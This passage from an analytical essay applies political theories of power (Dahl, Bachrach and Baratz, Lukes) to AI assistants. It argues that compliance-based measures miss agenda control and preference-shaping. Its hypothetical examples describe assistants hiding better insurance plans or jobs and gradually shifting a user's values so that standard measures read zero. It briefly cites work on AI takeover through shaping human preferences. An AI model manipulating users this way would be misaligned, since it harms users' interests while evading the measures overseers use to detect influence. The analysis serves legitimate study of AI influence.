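# Agenda-Setting and Preference-Shaping by AI: Power That Compliance Measures Do Not Detect

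## Three dimensions of power and how they are applied to AI

In political theory, one party has power over another when it can affect what the other does, has or wants. Since the 1960s, political theorists have argued that much power operates before any open conflict, by affecting which choices and facts reach people or what they want. They distinguish three dimensions, or faces, of power: prevailing in open conflict, keeping issues and options away from any decision, and shaping what people want so that no conflict arises. An AI assistant that picks out options, summarizes arguments and talks with the same person for months could plausibly exercise all three.

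Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him find health insurance. He wants a low monthly payment and he wants to keep his doctor. Thirty plans are open to him (the full list). The assistant presents three (the shown list), describes each one fairly and recommends none. He picks one that has a low payment and covers his doctor. The assistant never refused him, argued with him or pressed him. But it left out twenty-seven plans, some of which might have suited him better, and a different three would have led him to a different insurer. A compliance-based measure would not detect this influence, because it finds power only where someone acts against their own stated preference or yields to a request or advice.

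### Dahl and the contested decision

The modern debate starts with *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to define power precisely enough to study it systematically. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B "would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a crossing where most would usually go straight on.

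He then wrote this as a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does some particular thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, which Dahl labelled M after the German *Macht*, is

M = p₁ − p₂

His example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1 in 100, M is zero and the professor has no power over Jones's holiday reading, at least by that means. If a threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in 100, M is 0.98.

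The formula does not include conflict, so it applies to the insurance case unchanged. Suppose the man buys a given plan with probability 0.4 when the assistant shows it and 0.05 when it does not. Then M for that plan is 0.35, even though nobody disagreed. Dahl adds that M does not depend on what A intends, which makes it easier to apply when A might be software. He did limit the relation to human beings, but his stated reason was that they would give theorists enough to study.

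Dahl's big empirical study, the 1961 book *Who Governs?*, measured power more narrowly. *The Faces of Power Revisited*, by the political scientist David Baldwin, recounts that Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the alternative that went through, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. Whoever had the largest share of the successes counted as the most influential. Different people came out on top in different areas, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also held that a key issue should involve actual disagreement between groups, because disagreement, like an experiment, lets the researcher see who prevails.

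Baldwin points out that the tally of successes was only one of six measures in the book. He argues that Dahl's critics mistook a narrow measure for a narrow concept, and that the 1957 definition already covers everything later writers claimed to add. He seems to be right about the definition, but the critics were right that the tally was narrow. A study of AI can easily start with a broad definition of influence and end up counting only overridden preferences, because those are the cases that leave a record.

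When an AI system refuses a request, it exercises the kind of power that the New Haven method can count. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives the example of image generators that will not produce a picture with a celebrity's face. Lazar rightly classes this as the removal of an option, but the user still knows what they asked for and that they did not get it. The conflict is therefore open, and anyone with the transcript can see that the system prevailed.

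### Issues that never reach a decision

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argues, partly from Dahl's own evidence, that his New Haven tally missed one side of power. New Haven's mayor dealt with a citizens' commission that neither initiated proposals nor vetoed his. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was nearly powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill at judging what the commission would support. Counting vetoes cannot settle the question, because there would be none under either explanation.

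In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) describe nondecision-making as the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to describe how any political organization lets some conflicts in and keeps others out. Their example is a small town that its researchers called Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, and no one had ever ruled against them, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that most of its leaders were not professionals.

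Bachrach and Baratz granted that a nondecision is invisible to the naked eye, but said that an investigator can still find the latent issue (the administrators will describe their grievances if asked) and observe the rules and values that keep it from being raised. Their 1970 book tightened the definition of a nondecision to a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge, whether open or latent, to the decision-maker's values or interests.

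Something like Springdale happens with AI when users learn what an assistant refuses and stop asking. The refusals disappear from the logs, but the restriction remains. The insurance case fits less well. By showing the man three plans out of thirty, the assistant exercises agenda control, meaning it determines which options, issues or facts a person gets to consider. But the man had no grievance and was challenging no one, so this was not a nondecision under the 1970 definition. It would be closer to one if the assistant's maker earned a commission on the three plans and customers would have demanded one of the other twenty-seven had they known about it. Writers on AI often treat any narrowing of options as the second dimension of power. This is a reasonable extension, but it drops Bachrach and Baratz's requirement that there be a conflict, even a hidden one.

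An AI assistant can control the agenda by selecting facts, much as it can by selecting options. For example, a resident asks an assistant to summarize a local dispute over a new housing development, and the summary covers traffic and property prices but omits the tenants who would lose their homes. The resident then forms a view about the development without considering those tenants. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a center of power alongside the state, companies and the people, distinguishes epistemic power, which selects what will serve as fact, from narrative power, which shapes how people interpret the facts. A summary can exercise both. Omitting the tenants is agenda control. If the wording also leads the resident to care less about tenants in general, the summary exercises the third dimension of power, because it shapes the resident's preferences.

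### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz reserved the strict sense of "power" for cases where two parties are in conflict and one complies with the other out of fear of a sanction. They imagine an armed sentry who shouts "halt" at a man in uniform. The man stops, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. The gun makes no difference, so in their view the sentry exerts no power. This seems right about the sentry, but it leaves open whether whoever trained the soldier had power over him.

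The British social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) built his third dimension of power on cases of this sort in *Power*, first published in 1974 and revised in 2005 and 2021. On his account, A can exercise power by making B act against B's own wishes, but also by shaping those wishes. Lukes calls it the supreme exercise of power to get others "to have the desires you want them to have". He lists control of information, the mass media and the ordinary processes of socialization as ways to do this without brainwashing.

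Lukes objects mainly to Bachrach and Baratz's claim that an investigator who finds no grievance must presume a consensus. They had added that whether the consensus is genuine might be a question for a philosopher. Lukes answers that this rules out manipulated consensus by definition. People may have no complaint because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think their position is natural or ordained by God. He calls this a latent conflict between the interests of those who hold power and the *real interests* of those they exclude. Real interests are roughly what would be good for people, or what they would want under better conditions, whatever they say now. Whether an outsider can ever identify them is the most contested part of his view.

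An AI assistant shapes preferences when it changes what a user wants, as distinct from what she can choose. For example, a woman might tell an assistant in January that she wants to leave accountancy and paint. They talk most evenings, and the assistant is kind and sensible but keeps bringing up pensions and rent. By December she wants a promotion, and she is pleased when she gets one. Asking her then whether she is doing what she wants would not reveal the change, because she would say yes.

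A good friend might have had the same effect on the accountant, and might have been right. Lukes later reached a similar view. His 1974 text defined the exercise of power as affecting people contrary to their interests. In 2005 he called that a mistake, since one can be powerful by advancing other people's interests, and added that power is a capacity its holder may never need to use. He also conceded that he had treated people as having a single, unified set of interests, when anyone's interests are multiple and conflicting, as the accountant's surely are. So an assistant can have power over its user without having done anything wrong.

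### Attempts to fit AI to the scheme

Several writers have tried to place AI within the three dimensions. An early attempt, *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), proposes three levels that roughly follow Lukes: AI displaces everyday decisions, it changes the direction in which societies develop, and it may threaten humanity's existence. The match is loose because these levels differ in scale, while Lukes's dimensions differ in how power works. An AI system could shape what someone wants in a single private conversation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) follows Lukes more closely. It ties the first two dimensions to quantities in a mathematical model of an AI adviser and leaves the third outside the model.

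Lazar uses a different division, in which A can affect B's interests directly, change B's options, or change B's beliefs and desires. He also considers how much power A has, which the three dimensions do not determine. *Degree* is how large and robust the effects on B are, *scope* is how much of B's life they reach, and *concentration* is how many people are subject to the same A. An influence that is trivial for each person can be large in total. For example, if a population is evenly divided before an election, A can decide the result by changing each voter's likelihood of supporting a candidate by a fraction of a percent.

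In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, an issues paper from Columbia University, Zachary Tumin and Rasmus Edelmann (2025) argue that AI brings a fourth face of power, which they call pre-emptive power. Systems with this power forecast events and act on the forecasts before anyone faces a decision. Such a system continuously makes predictions, ranks possible futures by importance, prescribes a response, puts resources and defaults in place ahead of time, and triggers the prepared action when conditions are met. One of their examples is the hospital software that determines which patients look high-risk on a clinician's screen.

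This may not need a new face of power. Software that moves some patients to the top of a screen and pushes others down is exercising agenda control, and Bachrach and Baratz had already written about power that operates before the visible decision. Tumin and Edelmann's addition is forecasting at machine speed, which lets a system set the terms of a choice before anyone has thought of making it. They also insist that this power belongs to the whole arrangement of data, models, staff routines and rules, not to the technology alone.

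### Whose power is it?

That leaves open whether the assistant or the people behind it had power over the man in the insurance case. In a new preface to his book, written four years after the 2021 edition and available on the website of the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes mostly declines to discuss AI because events are moving too fast for confident claims. But he does take a position on who can have power. He says we attribute social and political power to individual or collective agents, and he does not count machines or algorithms among them. He adds that our concern is with "the power of humans", since we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests.

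He supports this by citing Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who argue that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, like print, libraries or markets. They say the models reorganize information that people have produced and have no conception of truth and falsity and no goals of their own. Lukes adds that the models lack independent moral judgment. The claim that models reorganize information is the weaker part of the case, since systems that plan and carry out long tasks for their users do more than that.

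The point about responsibility is much stronger. People trained the insurance assistant, decided what it would optimize, and perhaps signed a contract with three insurers. If the public says that "the AI" chose the plans, it overlooks those people. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer) finds that when influential technology commentators publicly describe AI as an agent, they obscure the human role in developing it. This matters because a regulator can do little about a ranking except question the company about its rules and fine it.

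Like Lukes, Lazar attributes power only to agents and not, for his purposes, to impersonal social structures. He says that a system that only applies rules someone programmed into it may be just a tool, and that the people who put it in place hold the power. He disagrees with Lukes about systems whose behavior comes from their own learning and which operate at a speed and scale that their designers cannot effectively control. He proposes that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. These conditions do not require consciousness or moral agency. He thinks OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

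The best case for Lazar's view is a version of the insurance example without a contract. Nobody at the company chose the three plans or had a view about them. The assistant learned to favor certain insurers during training. No employee has noticed this, and none could read the millions of conversations in which it happens. Saying that the company exercised power over the man by leaving out the other twenty-seven plans would attribute to it a choice it neither made nor knew about. Philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* takes a similar view of future systems. It applies Dahl's definition with AI as A and, citing Lukes, notes that a system could also gain influence over civilization by shaping human preferences and beliefs.

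Lukes could answer that power does not require awareness. Bachrach and Baratz said as much about elites whose dominance no one had seriously challenged, and Lukes has always agreed with them. So the company may have had power over the man without knowing it. But if power requires neither awareness nor intention, the main reason left to deny that the assistant has power is that it has no interests for that power to advance. Baldwin disputes this requirement on separate grounds. He reports that Lukes no longer claims that power must harm those subject to it but still holds that it must benefit its holder. He objects that this makes it hard to analyze cases like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and argues that whether power benefits its holder should be determined case by case. If he is right, an assistant's lack of interests does not rule out its having power.

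Lazar's third condition is also hard to apply, because control comes in degrees. A company can retrain its assistant or rewrite its instructions, but it cannot supervise each answer. It may therefore control the assistant's general tendencies without effectively controlling the particular list that one man sees. Perhaps both have power over him, the company through the tendencies and the assistant through the list. Lukes would deny that the assistant has power, since he does not attribute power to machines at all. Lazar's conditions allow both to have power if a company can effectively control an assistant's tendencies but not its particular answers, and this may be the most accurate description of the insurance case.

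Who counts as A affects measurement because it changes the baseline, which is the situation without A's influence that a measure compares with what happened. If A is the company, the natural baseline is the same assistant under different instructions. If A is the assistant, the natural baseline is the man searching by himself or with some other tool. A compliance-based measure uses neither baseline and instead compares what the man said he wanted with what he did. These agree, so the measure gives a reading of zero for both the company and the assistant.

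## Why comparing stated preferences with behavior gives a reading of zero

Compliance-based measures, like Dahl's tally in New Haven, rely on finding open conflict. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, such a measure applied to an AI assistant gives a reading of zero whatever the assistant does to a person's options or wants.

### Three compliance-based measures

The *departure share* is the share of choices that depart from the chooser's stated ranking. Suppose researchers observe n choices. In choice i the person ranks some options, putting tᵢ first, and then chooses cᵢ. The departure share is

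D = (number of choices where cᵢ ≠ tᵢ) / n

Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose (revealed preferences), while philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly (stated preferences). D counts how often the two disagree. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how research on recommender systems, the software that picks songs or videos for each user, uses both kinds of evidence. Developers mostly rely on past behavior because they found that users' ratings were worse at predicting what users would do.

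The *give-way share* is the share of cases where a person wanted something else and gave way. Let wᵢ be what she wanted beforehand, aᵢ what the AI system asked for or advised, and cᵢ what she finally chose:

G = (number of cases where wᵢ ≠ aᵢ and cᵢ = aᵢ) / n

Laboratory studies use a similar measure called the switch fraction, which has the same numerator but divides by the number of cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. Eight used the switch fraction, and eight used the agreement fraction, which is how often the person's decision matches the AI's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agreement fraction cannot separate people who relied on the AI from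 people who would have given the same answer anyway, a problem the switch fraction is meant to fix.

*Weight of advice* applies to numerical estimates and measures how far a person moves toward the advice:

W = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, is advised 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, so W is 0.25. W is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this measure to compare advice from AI with advice from people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) likewise compared people's forecasts before and after they saw advice. Its participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant program.

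The switch fraction and weight of advice both require an answer given before the advice, so researchers usually have participants answer, see the advice, and answer again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a binary prediction about that person, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a similar sequence. Neither measure can be calculated when participants see the advice from the start, or in most everyday conversations with an assistant, because there is no first answer to compare.

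Researchers built the switch fraction and weight of advice to study how people use advice, and both work reasonably well for that purpose. But a low score doesn't show that an AI system has little power over its users.

### When the assistant picks the list

Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant to find her a new job. Five jobs are open to her, and if she knew about all of them she would value them at 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3. The assistant shows her the last three and recommends none of them. She takes the job she values at 6.

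She chose the job she ranks first among those she has seen, so D is zero. Nobody asked her for anything, so G is zero too. But she ended up with a job worth 6 when she could have had one worth 10, a loss of 4.

The zero does not depend on these particular numbers. The general argument runs as follows.

1. Let F be the full list and u(x) the value to her of option x. The assistant picks a shown list S, which can be any part of F with at least one item.
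2. She takes the best item on S. Call it c(S).
3. A researcher asks her to rank her options. She knows only about the items on S, so she ranks those and puts c(S) first.
4. Her choice and her first-ranked option are therefore the same, and D is zero. Nothing in steps 2 and 3 depended on which items S contains, so D is zero for every list.
5. G is zero as well. If the assistant recommends nothing, she has nothing to give way to. If it recommends c(S), she wanted that already. If it recommends some other item on S, she turns it down, because she takes the best one.

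Her loss, the value of the best item on F minus the value of c(S), depends entirely on the list. Of the ten ways to choose three jobs out of five, six include the job worth 10, three have the 8 as their best job, and one has the 6. If the list were drawn at random, her average loss would be 1, but this assistant chose the worst of the ten. If it were free to show just one job, it could lead her to any of the five, including the one worth 3, and D and G would be zero every time.

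We can see what has gone wrong by asking what would have happened if the nurse had wanted something else. The political theorist Brian Barry built this question into his definition of power, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out and criticizes. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome, whether or not anyone opposes it. He separates this from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying.

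Suppose the assistant is steering the nurse toward the job worth 6. If it shows three jobs, it succeeds only if she likes that one best, which she does in two of the six possible preference orderings. If it shows only that job and she has to take a job, it succeeds whatever she prefers. So the shorter list gives the assistant more power by Barry's test. D and G cannot detect this difference because they depend only on her actual preferences.

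Lukes and Haglund think that Barry and his follower Keith Dowding attribute too much to luck. They argue that powerful actors can shape options and control agendas before anyone can organize against them, so explicit opposition may never appear. This argument also fits the nurse's case.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

Now suppose the assistant hides nothing. The nurse is choosing between two jobs, P and Q, and she cares about pay and living close to her family. P scores 9 on pay and 3 on closeness, and Q scores 4 and 9. If w is the weight she puts on pay and 1 − w the weight she puts on closeness, P is worth 9w + 3(1 − w) to her and Q is worth 4w + 9(1 − w).

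| Job | Pay | Closeness to family | Value when w = 0.3 | Value when w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

When she starts looking, w is 0.3 and she prefers Q. Over several weeks the assistant keeps bringing the conversation back to salaries, and w rises to 0.7. A researcher then asks her to rank the two jobs. She puts P first and takes it. D is zero, because her choice matches her ranking. G is also zero, because if the assistant now recommends P, it is recommending what she already wants.

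Call her earlier preferences u₀ and her later ones u₁. If the researcher asks only after the change, she both reports and chooses the top option under u₁. Her report and her choice agree whatever u₁ is, so the comparison gives zero whether her values have completely reversed or not changed at all. In this example, the assistant doesn't have to shift her preferences very far. The two jobs are equally good when w is 6/11, or about 0.55, and she chooses P at any higher weight.

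It is harder to say what she lost here than in the five-job case, where her values stayed fixed and she lost 4 by those values. Taking P instead of Q leaves her 2.7 worse off by her old weights (7.5 − 4.8) but 1.7 better off by her new ones (7.2 − 5.5). The arithmetic does not determine which weights to use. Lukes's idea of real interests is an attempt to answer that question, but we don't need an answer to recognize that the assistant changed her choice.

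Choosing which options go on the list can also change the person's preferences. Franklin and colleagues argue that preferences guide people's choices, but that people also come to like what they have been choosing. In their framework, the setting in which people choose also affects preferences directly. So a nurse who sees mostly high-paying jobs for months, and applies for some of them, might come to care more about pay even if nobody tried to persuade her. A recommender system that then infers her preferences from her applications would put the weight on pay near 0.7 and show her more high-paying jobs.

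### When the starting estimate has already moved

Weight of advice fails in a slightly different way. Suppose the nurse wants to know what salary to ask for. Left to herself she would say 50 (in thousands of dollars). Before she gives anyone a figure, she reads the assistant's summary of local pay, which dwells on the hospitals that pay most, and her estimate rises to 60. A researcher now records 60 as her initial estimate. The assistant advises 60, and her final answer is 60:

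W = (60 − 60) / (60 − 60) = 0/0

The ratio is undefined. If the researcher had recorded her unaided estimate, W would have been (60 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 1, the score of someone who adopts the advice completely.

The obvious way to handle 0/0 cases is to drop them, which does no harm if people form their first estimate without help from the AI. In the city manager game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for example, participants made their first forecast from a task card, before any advice for that round appeared. But if an AI system had written the card, dropping the 0/0 cases would remove the trials in which the card had already led people to the AI's number.

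Weight of advice can also be zero. If the assistant advises 64 and the nurse stays at 60, W is 0 and she seems to ignore AI, even though the summary has moved her estimate by 10.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same gap. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed sort each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right or wrong. Of the eight possible combinations, the four in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong don't count toward either of the method's scores. Leaving them out makes sense if the person and the AI reached their answers independently. But the better an AI system is at shaping people's first answers, the more of its influence falls in the four combinations that the scores leave out.

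First answers are even harder to find outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the three-stage design requires cleanly separating the user's contribution from the AI's, which conversations with a language model do not allow. The model affects how users frame a problem, what words they use and which ideas come up before it gives anything that looks like a recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe an assistant that gives a user arguments for each of two options and recommends neither. Without a recommendation to compare with the user's choice, neither the switch fraction nor weight of advice can be calculated.

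### What the result depends on

The argument assumes that the nurse always takes the best item she can see, but real people make mistakes. If she picks carelessly one time in ten, D will be about 0.1 instead of zero. As long as she is equally careless with every list, D will be about 0.1 for all of them, so we still can't tell from D which list the assistant chose.

The assumption about what the researcher asks matters far more. If the researcher shows the nurse all five jobs and asks her to rank them, she puts the 10 first. She took the 6, so D is now 1. Asking for preferences over the full list therefore reveals agenda control, and it is an easy improvement where a full list exists.

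To calculate D, the researcher has to get the full list from somewhere other than the assistant. That is possible for jobs or insurance plans, but there is no full list of the facts that a summary might have included. D also sets a demanding standard, because it compares the nurse's choice with what she would have picked if she had known everything. Suppose that, searching by herself, she would have found only the jobs worth 5 and 3. The assistant's list then left her better off by 1, but D is still 1. This shows that she missed a better job, but not that the assistant made her miss it.

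The full list does not help with preference-shaping. The nurse could see both P and Q the whole time, and with her new weights she would rank P above Q. The researcher would need to have asked her before the conversations began. D would then be 1, since she said Q and took P, but it would also be 1 if her rent had gone up and she had decided for herself that she needed the money. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with people who did not talk to the assistant, which several of the alternative measures try to provide. Timing is also a practical problem. In experiments with AI autocomplete, for instance, the tool can influence people's opinions while they are still writing them down.

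### Dahl's definition counts both

Dahl's measure M, the difference that A's action makes to the probability that B does something, detects the influence in both examples. In the five-job example, the baseline is an assistant that shows all five. The nurse takes the 6 with probability 1 when she sees the short list and 0 when she sees the full one, so M is 1. In the two-job example, the baseline is the same nurse without the weeks of conversation. She takes P with probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so M is again 1.

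The calculation does not include her wishes. In an earlier article, *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015), Baldwin writes that Dahl's concept "implies nothing about the preferences of B". Even Lukes now largely accepts this. Baldwin reports that in 2015 Lukes admitted that the 1957 definition covers the second and third dimensions of power, though he complained that it was too broad to have guided Dahl's research in New Haven.

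The failure comes at a later step, when a researcher replaces Dahl's "would not otherwise do" with a preference that the person states at the time. A researcher might do this because nobody can observe what the nurse would otherwise have done, while asking her what she wants is quick. The replacement works well when A openly overrides B, since B formed the preference without A's help and still holds it. It stops working when A has chosen which options B can have a preference about, or has changed the preference itself.

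Dahl ran into a version of this problem in 1957, when he and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. His definition required knowing each senator's position before the vote, but no systematic record of those positions existed, so they used the votes themselves. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who had no position, and voted with whichever side he guessed would win, would come out at the top of the ranking even though the Senate had power over him.

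Comparing stated preferences with behavior credits the chameleon with power he lacks and misses the power of the nurse's assistant for the same reason, which is that it uses a record made after the influence in place of one made before it. Dahl's other example of bad timing is closer to the nurse's case. A company president announces new policies and his officials always comply, so he seems to be in charge, but the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to him first. Recording the nurse's "initial" estimate after she has read the assistant's summary is the same mistake as observing the company only from the president's announcement onward.

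Dahl thought researchers would often have to use imperfect measures, and that the definition was worth keeping because it shows how each measure is defective. That seems like the right attitude to D, G and W. They are usable where there is good reason to think that the AI system did not influence the starting point.

Comparing people with and without AI does not require a starting preference. One experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) made AI advice available to some participants and not to others. Those with advice were about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgment when nothing was at stake, and the effect was not significantly different when something was. This difference is an example of Dahl's M, the probability of a response with AI minus the probability without it. A switch fraction would not measure the effect, because it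 counts moves toward the AI's answer and not whether people still feel able to withhold an answer.

M has limits. It doesn't measure whether the nurse is better or worse off, and it equals 1 for both the short list and the changed weights, although these are very different things to do to someone. It also depends on the baseline. Because nobody can observe the same nurse both with and without the assistant, estimating M takes groups of people, or at least repeated choices. Models of AI influence can also leave out part of what M would count. For instance, the compliance rate in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* covers people who do as the advice directs, but not those whose wants have changed.

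### Welcome advice counts as giving way

Compliance-based measures can also overstate an assistant's power. Suppose the nurse has found the job worth 8 on her own and plans to apply for it. A different assistant tells her about the job worth 10, which she had missed. She is delighted and applies for that one instead. She wanted something else beforehand, the assistant advised a change, and she did what it advised, so G is 1. Weight of advice has the same problem. If she guesses a salary of 50, the assistant points her to the hospital's published pay scale, and she moves to the correct figure of 60, W is 1.

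Dahl's M would also be 1 here, and Dahl would be right to call this influence, because the second assistant changed what the nurse did. But M is meant to measure every kind of influence, while the give-way share is meant to measure only how many people yielded against their own wishes. The nurse changed her mind because she learned something, so she did not yield.

Researchers who study reliance know about this, and Raees and Papangelis stress that neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction shows whether people were right to follow the advice. One remedy is to measure how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. This works for identifying birds, a task in one of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, because there is a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that career guidance has no clear benchmark of this kind. The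 nurse's satisfaction is no substitute, because the nurse whose weights changed is satisfied too.

The departure share also gives false alarms because people's stated rankings are not very reliable. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. They also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior without making normative assumptions. So when the nurse ranks one job first and takes another, she may have made a mistake, or she may have told the researcher what she thought a good nurse would say. D goes up in either case, even if she has never used an AI system.

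These errors matter most when someone uses the scores to compare systems. The assistant that hid the two best jobs left the nurse 4 worse off, yet its give-way share is 0, while the one that told her about a better job left her 2 better off and has a share of 1. A company that tried to reduce its assistant's power over users by lowering this score would get a lower score by building the first assistant.

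## Case studies of power without open conflict, and the objections to them

Dahl's critics held that power could be exercised without open conflict, so they had to show what would have happened if that power had not been exercised. As Lukes points out, this is easy when there is open conflict. If A and B want different things and A prevails, a researcher can fairly assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Without visible conflict, the researcher needs some other reason to think that B would have acted or thought differently, and also has to find the mechanism by which A prevented it. Two American studies, one of air pollution in Indiana and one of a coal-mining valley in Appalachia, tried to provide both.

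### Dirty air in Gary

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained why some cities acted sooner than others. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, neighboring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Lukes describes the study's design in detail and admires it.

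East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it. Crenson argued that the company's reputation alone kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for a long time, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists raised it, company executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but did nothing to help or oppose them. One activist later said that they might have accomplished something if there had been a fight. The issue finally emerged largely because of the threat of state or federal action. Even then, Crenson found, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. Counting proposals and vetoes, as Dahl did, would have shown the company to have almost no power.

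Crenson used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was less likely to become one where industry kept silent about it. Cities preoccupied with business development also tended to ignore air pollution. This last result suggests that promoting one issue can push another aside even if nobody sets out to suppress it.

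This study uses East Chicago as a stand-in for Gary without a single dominant company. But Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its rule. Crenson thought party machines had little use for clean air because it gave them no specific benefits to hand out. A comparison of two cities cannot separate the party's effect from the company's. The data from the 51 cities help a little. Where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party wanted to bargain for industry's influence. By that pattern, Gary's party should have sped up action on clean air. This makes the company a likelier cause of the delay, but it conflicts somewhat with Crenson's own account, which includes the party in the explanation.

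Jobs are a more serious rival explanation. Lukes says that Gary's residents would rather not be poisoned, but only if cleaner air would not put them out of work. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, acting chief of air pollution control in the same industrial area in 1969. He said that sometimes a company only had to mention to a councilman that it could move its operation, and pollution policies would go unenforced. If people in Gary had the same fear, they may have stayed silent because they had decided to accept dirty air to keep their wages. But their silence would still have been a response to the company's power, since it could leave. So the jobs explanation mainly counts against the idea that U.S. Steel had changed what residents wanted.

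### A quiet valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa, who studied with Lukes at Oxford, examined Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia over a much longer period in *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982), first published in 1980. Great inequality there produced remarkably little protest. Facing South's *In Appalachia* describes one of the valley's absentee owners, the British-owned American Association. Its chairman, a former Lord Mayor of London, controlled an estimated 88 companies, and the American Association's listed value was half of one percent of his estimated wealth. People in the valley associated the company with tax evasion, lost land and lost jobs.

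Those grievances are one sign that quiet was not consent, but Gaventa's main evidence was historical. As Gaventa (2018) recalls in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, he argued that the quiet resulted from how power relationships had developed, starting with corporate control of land and minerals. Over time, this power let some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. At the extreme, people came to accept an unjust situation and even defend it. The baseline for comparison is therefore the same valley at other times, when it was under different pressures.

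Later events allow a before-and-after comparison. Over the following decades, activists' research into who owned the land led to two large community organizations, which grew out of small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. This suggests that people who had seemed resigned were ready to act once they had the facts and some means of acting on them. But most of the mining jobs disappeared over the same decades, so people may have organized because the companies had less left to take away. Gaventa and Schwartzman add in *Power and Just Transitions* that new forms of power appeared in the valley while old ones remained. This weakens the comparison, because there was never a period without the influence.

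The sociologist Charles Tilly listed reasons people might put up with domination, and Lukes reprints the list. People may be resisting in secret, or getting enough in return. They may be pursuing esteem or identity in ways that tie them to the system. They may be unaware of their true interests, held down by force and inertia, or lack the means to resist. Only being unaware of their interests is clearly a case of the third dimension of power. Tilly thought all of these could be true together, and in the Clear Fork Valley several probably were.

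A related explanation requires no powerful opponent. Clean air or a fair tax on coal land would benefit everyone a little, while the work of campaigning falls on a few, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for inferring from people's powerlessness that somebody powerful must be stopping them. In his view, business is often just "systematically lucky", meaning that it gets what it wants without acting because of how society is arranged. Lukes and Haglund report his test for telling luck from power, which is that a merely lucky group will be unable to respond when someone challenges its interests. U.S. Steel's influence over the ordinance suggests that it had more than luck. Residents of East Chicago also faced the same difficulty in organizing but got their rule thirteen years earlier, so this difficulty cannot explain the whole delay.

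Gaventa's valley has no such comparison case, so Dowding's explanation is harder to rule out there. Lukes and Haglund answer with examples of powerful actors making it harder to organize, such as American companies that break the laws protecting workers who try to form unions and face only mild penalties. This is a fair point, but it has to be shown in each case, and a collective action problem is not itself evidence that powerful actors made organizing harder.

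### Too many things that did not happen

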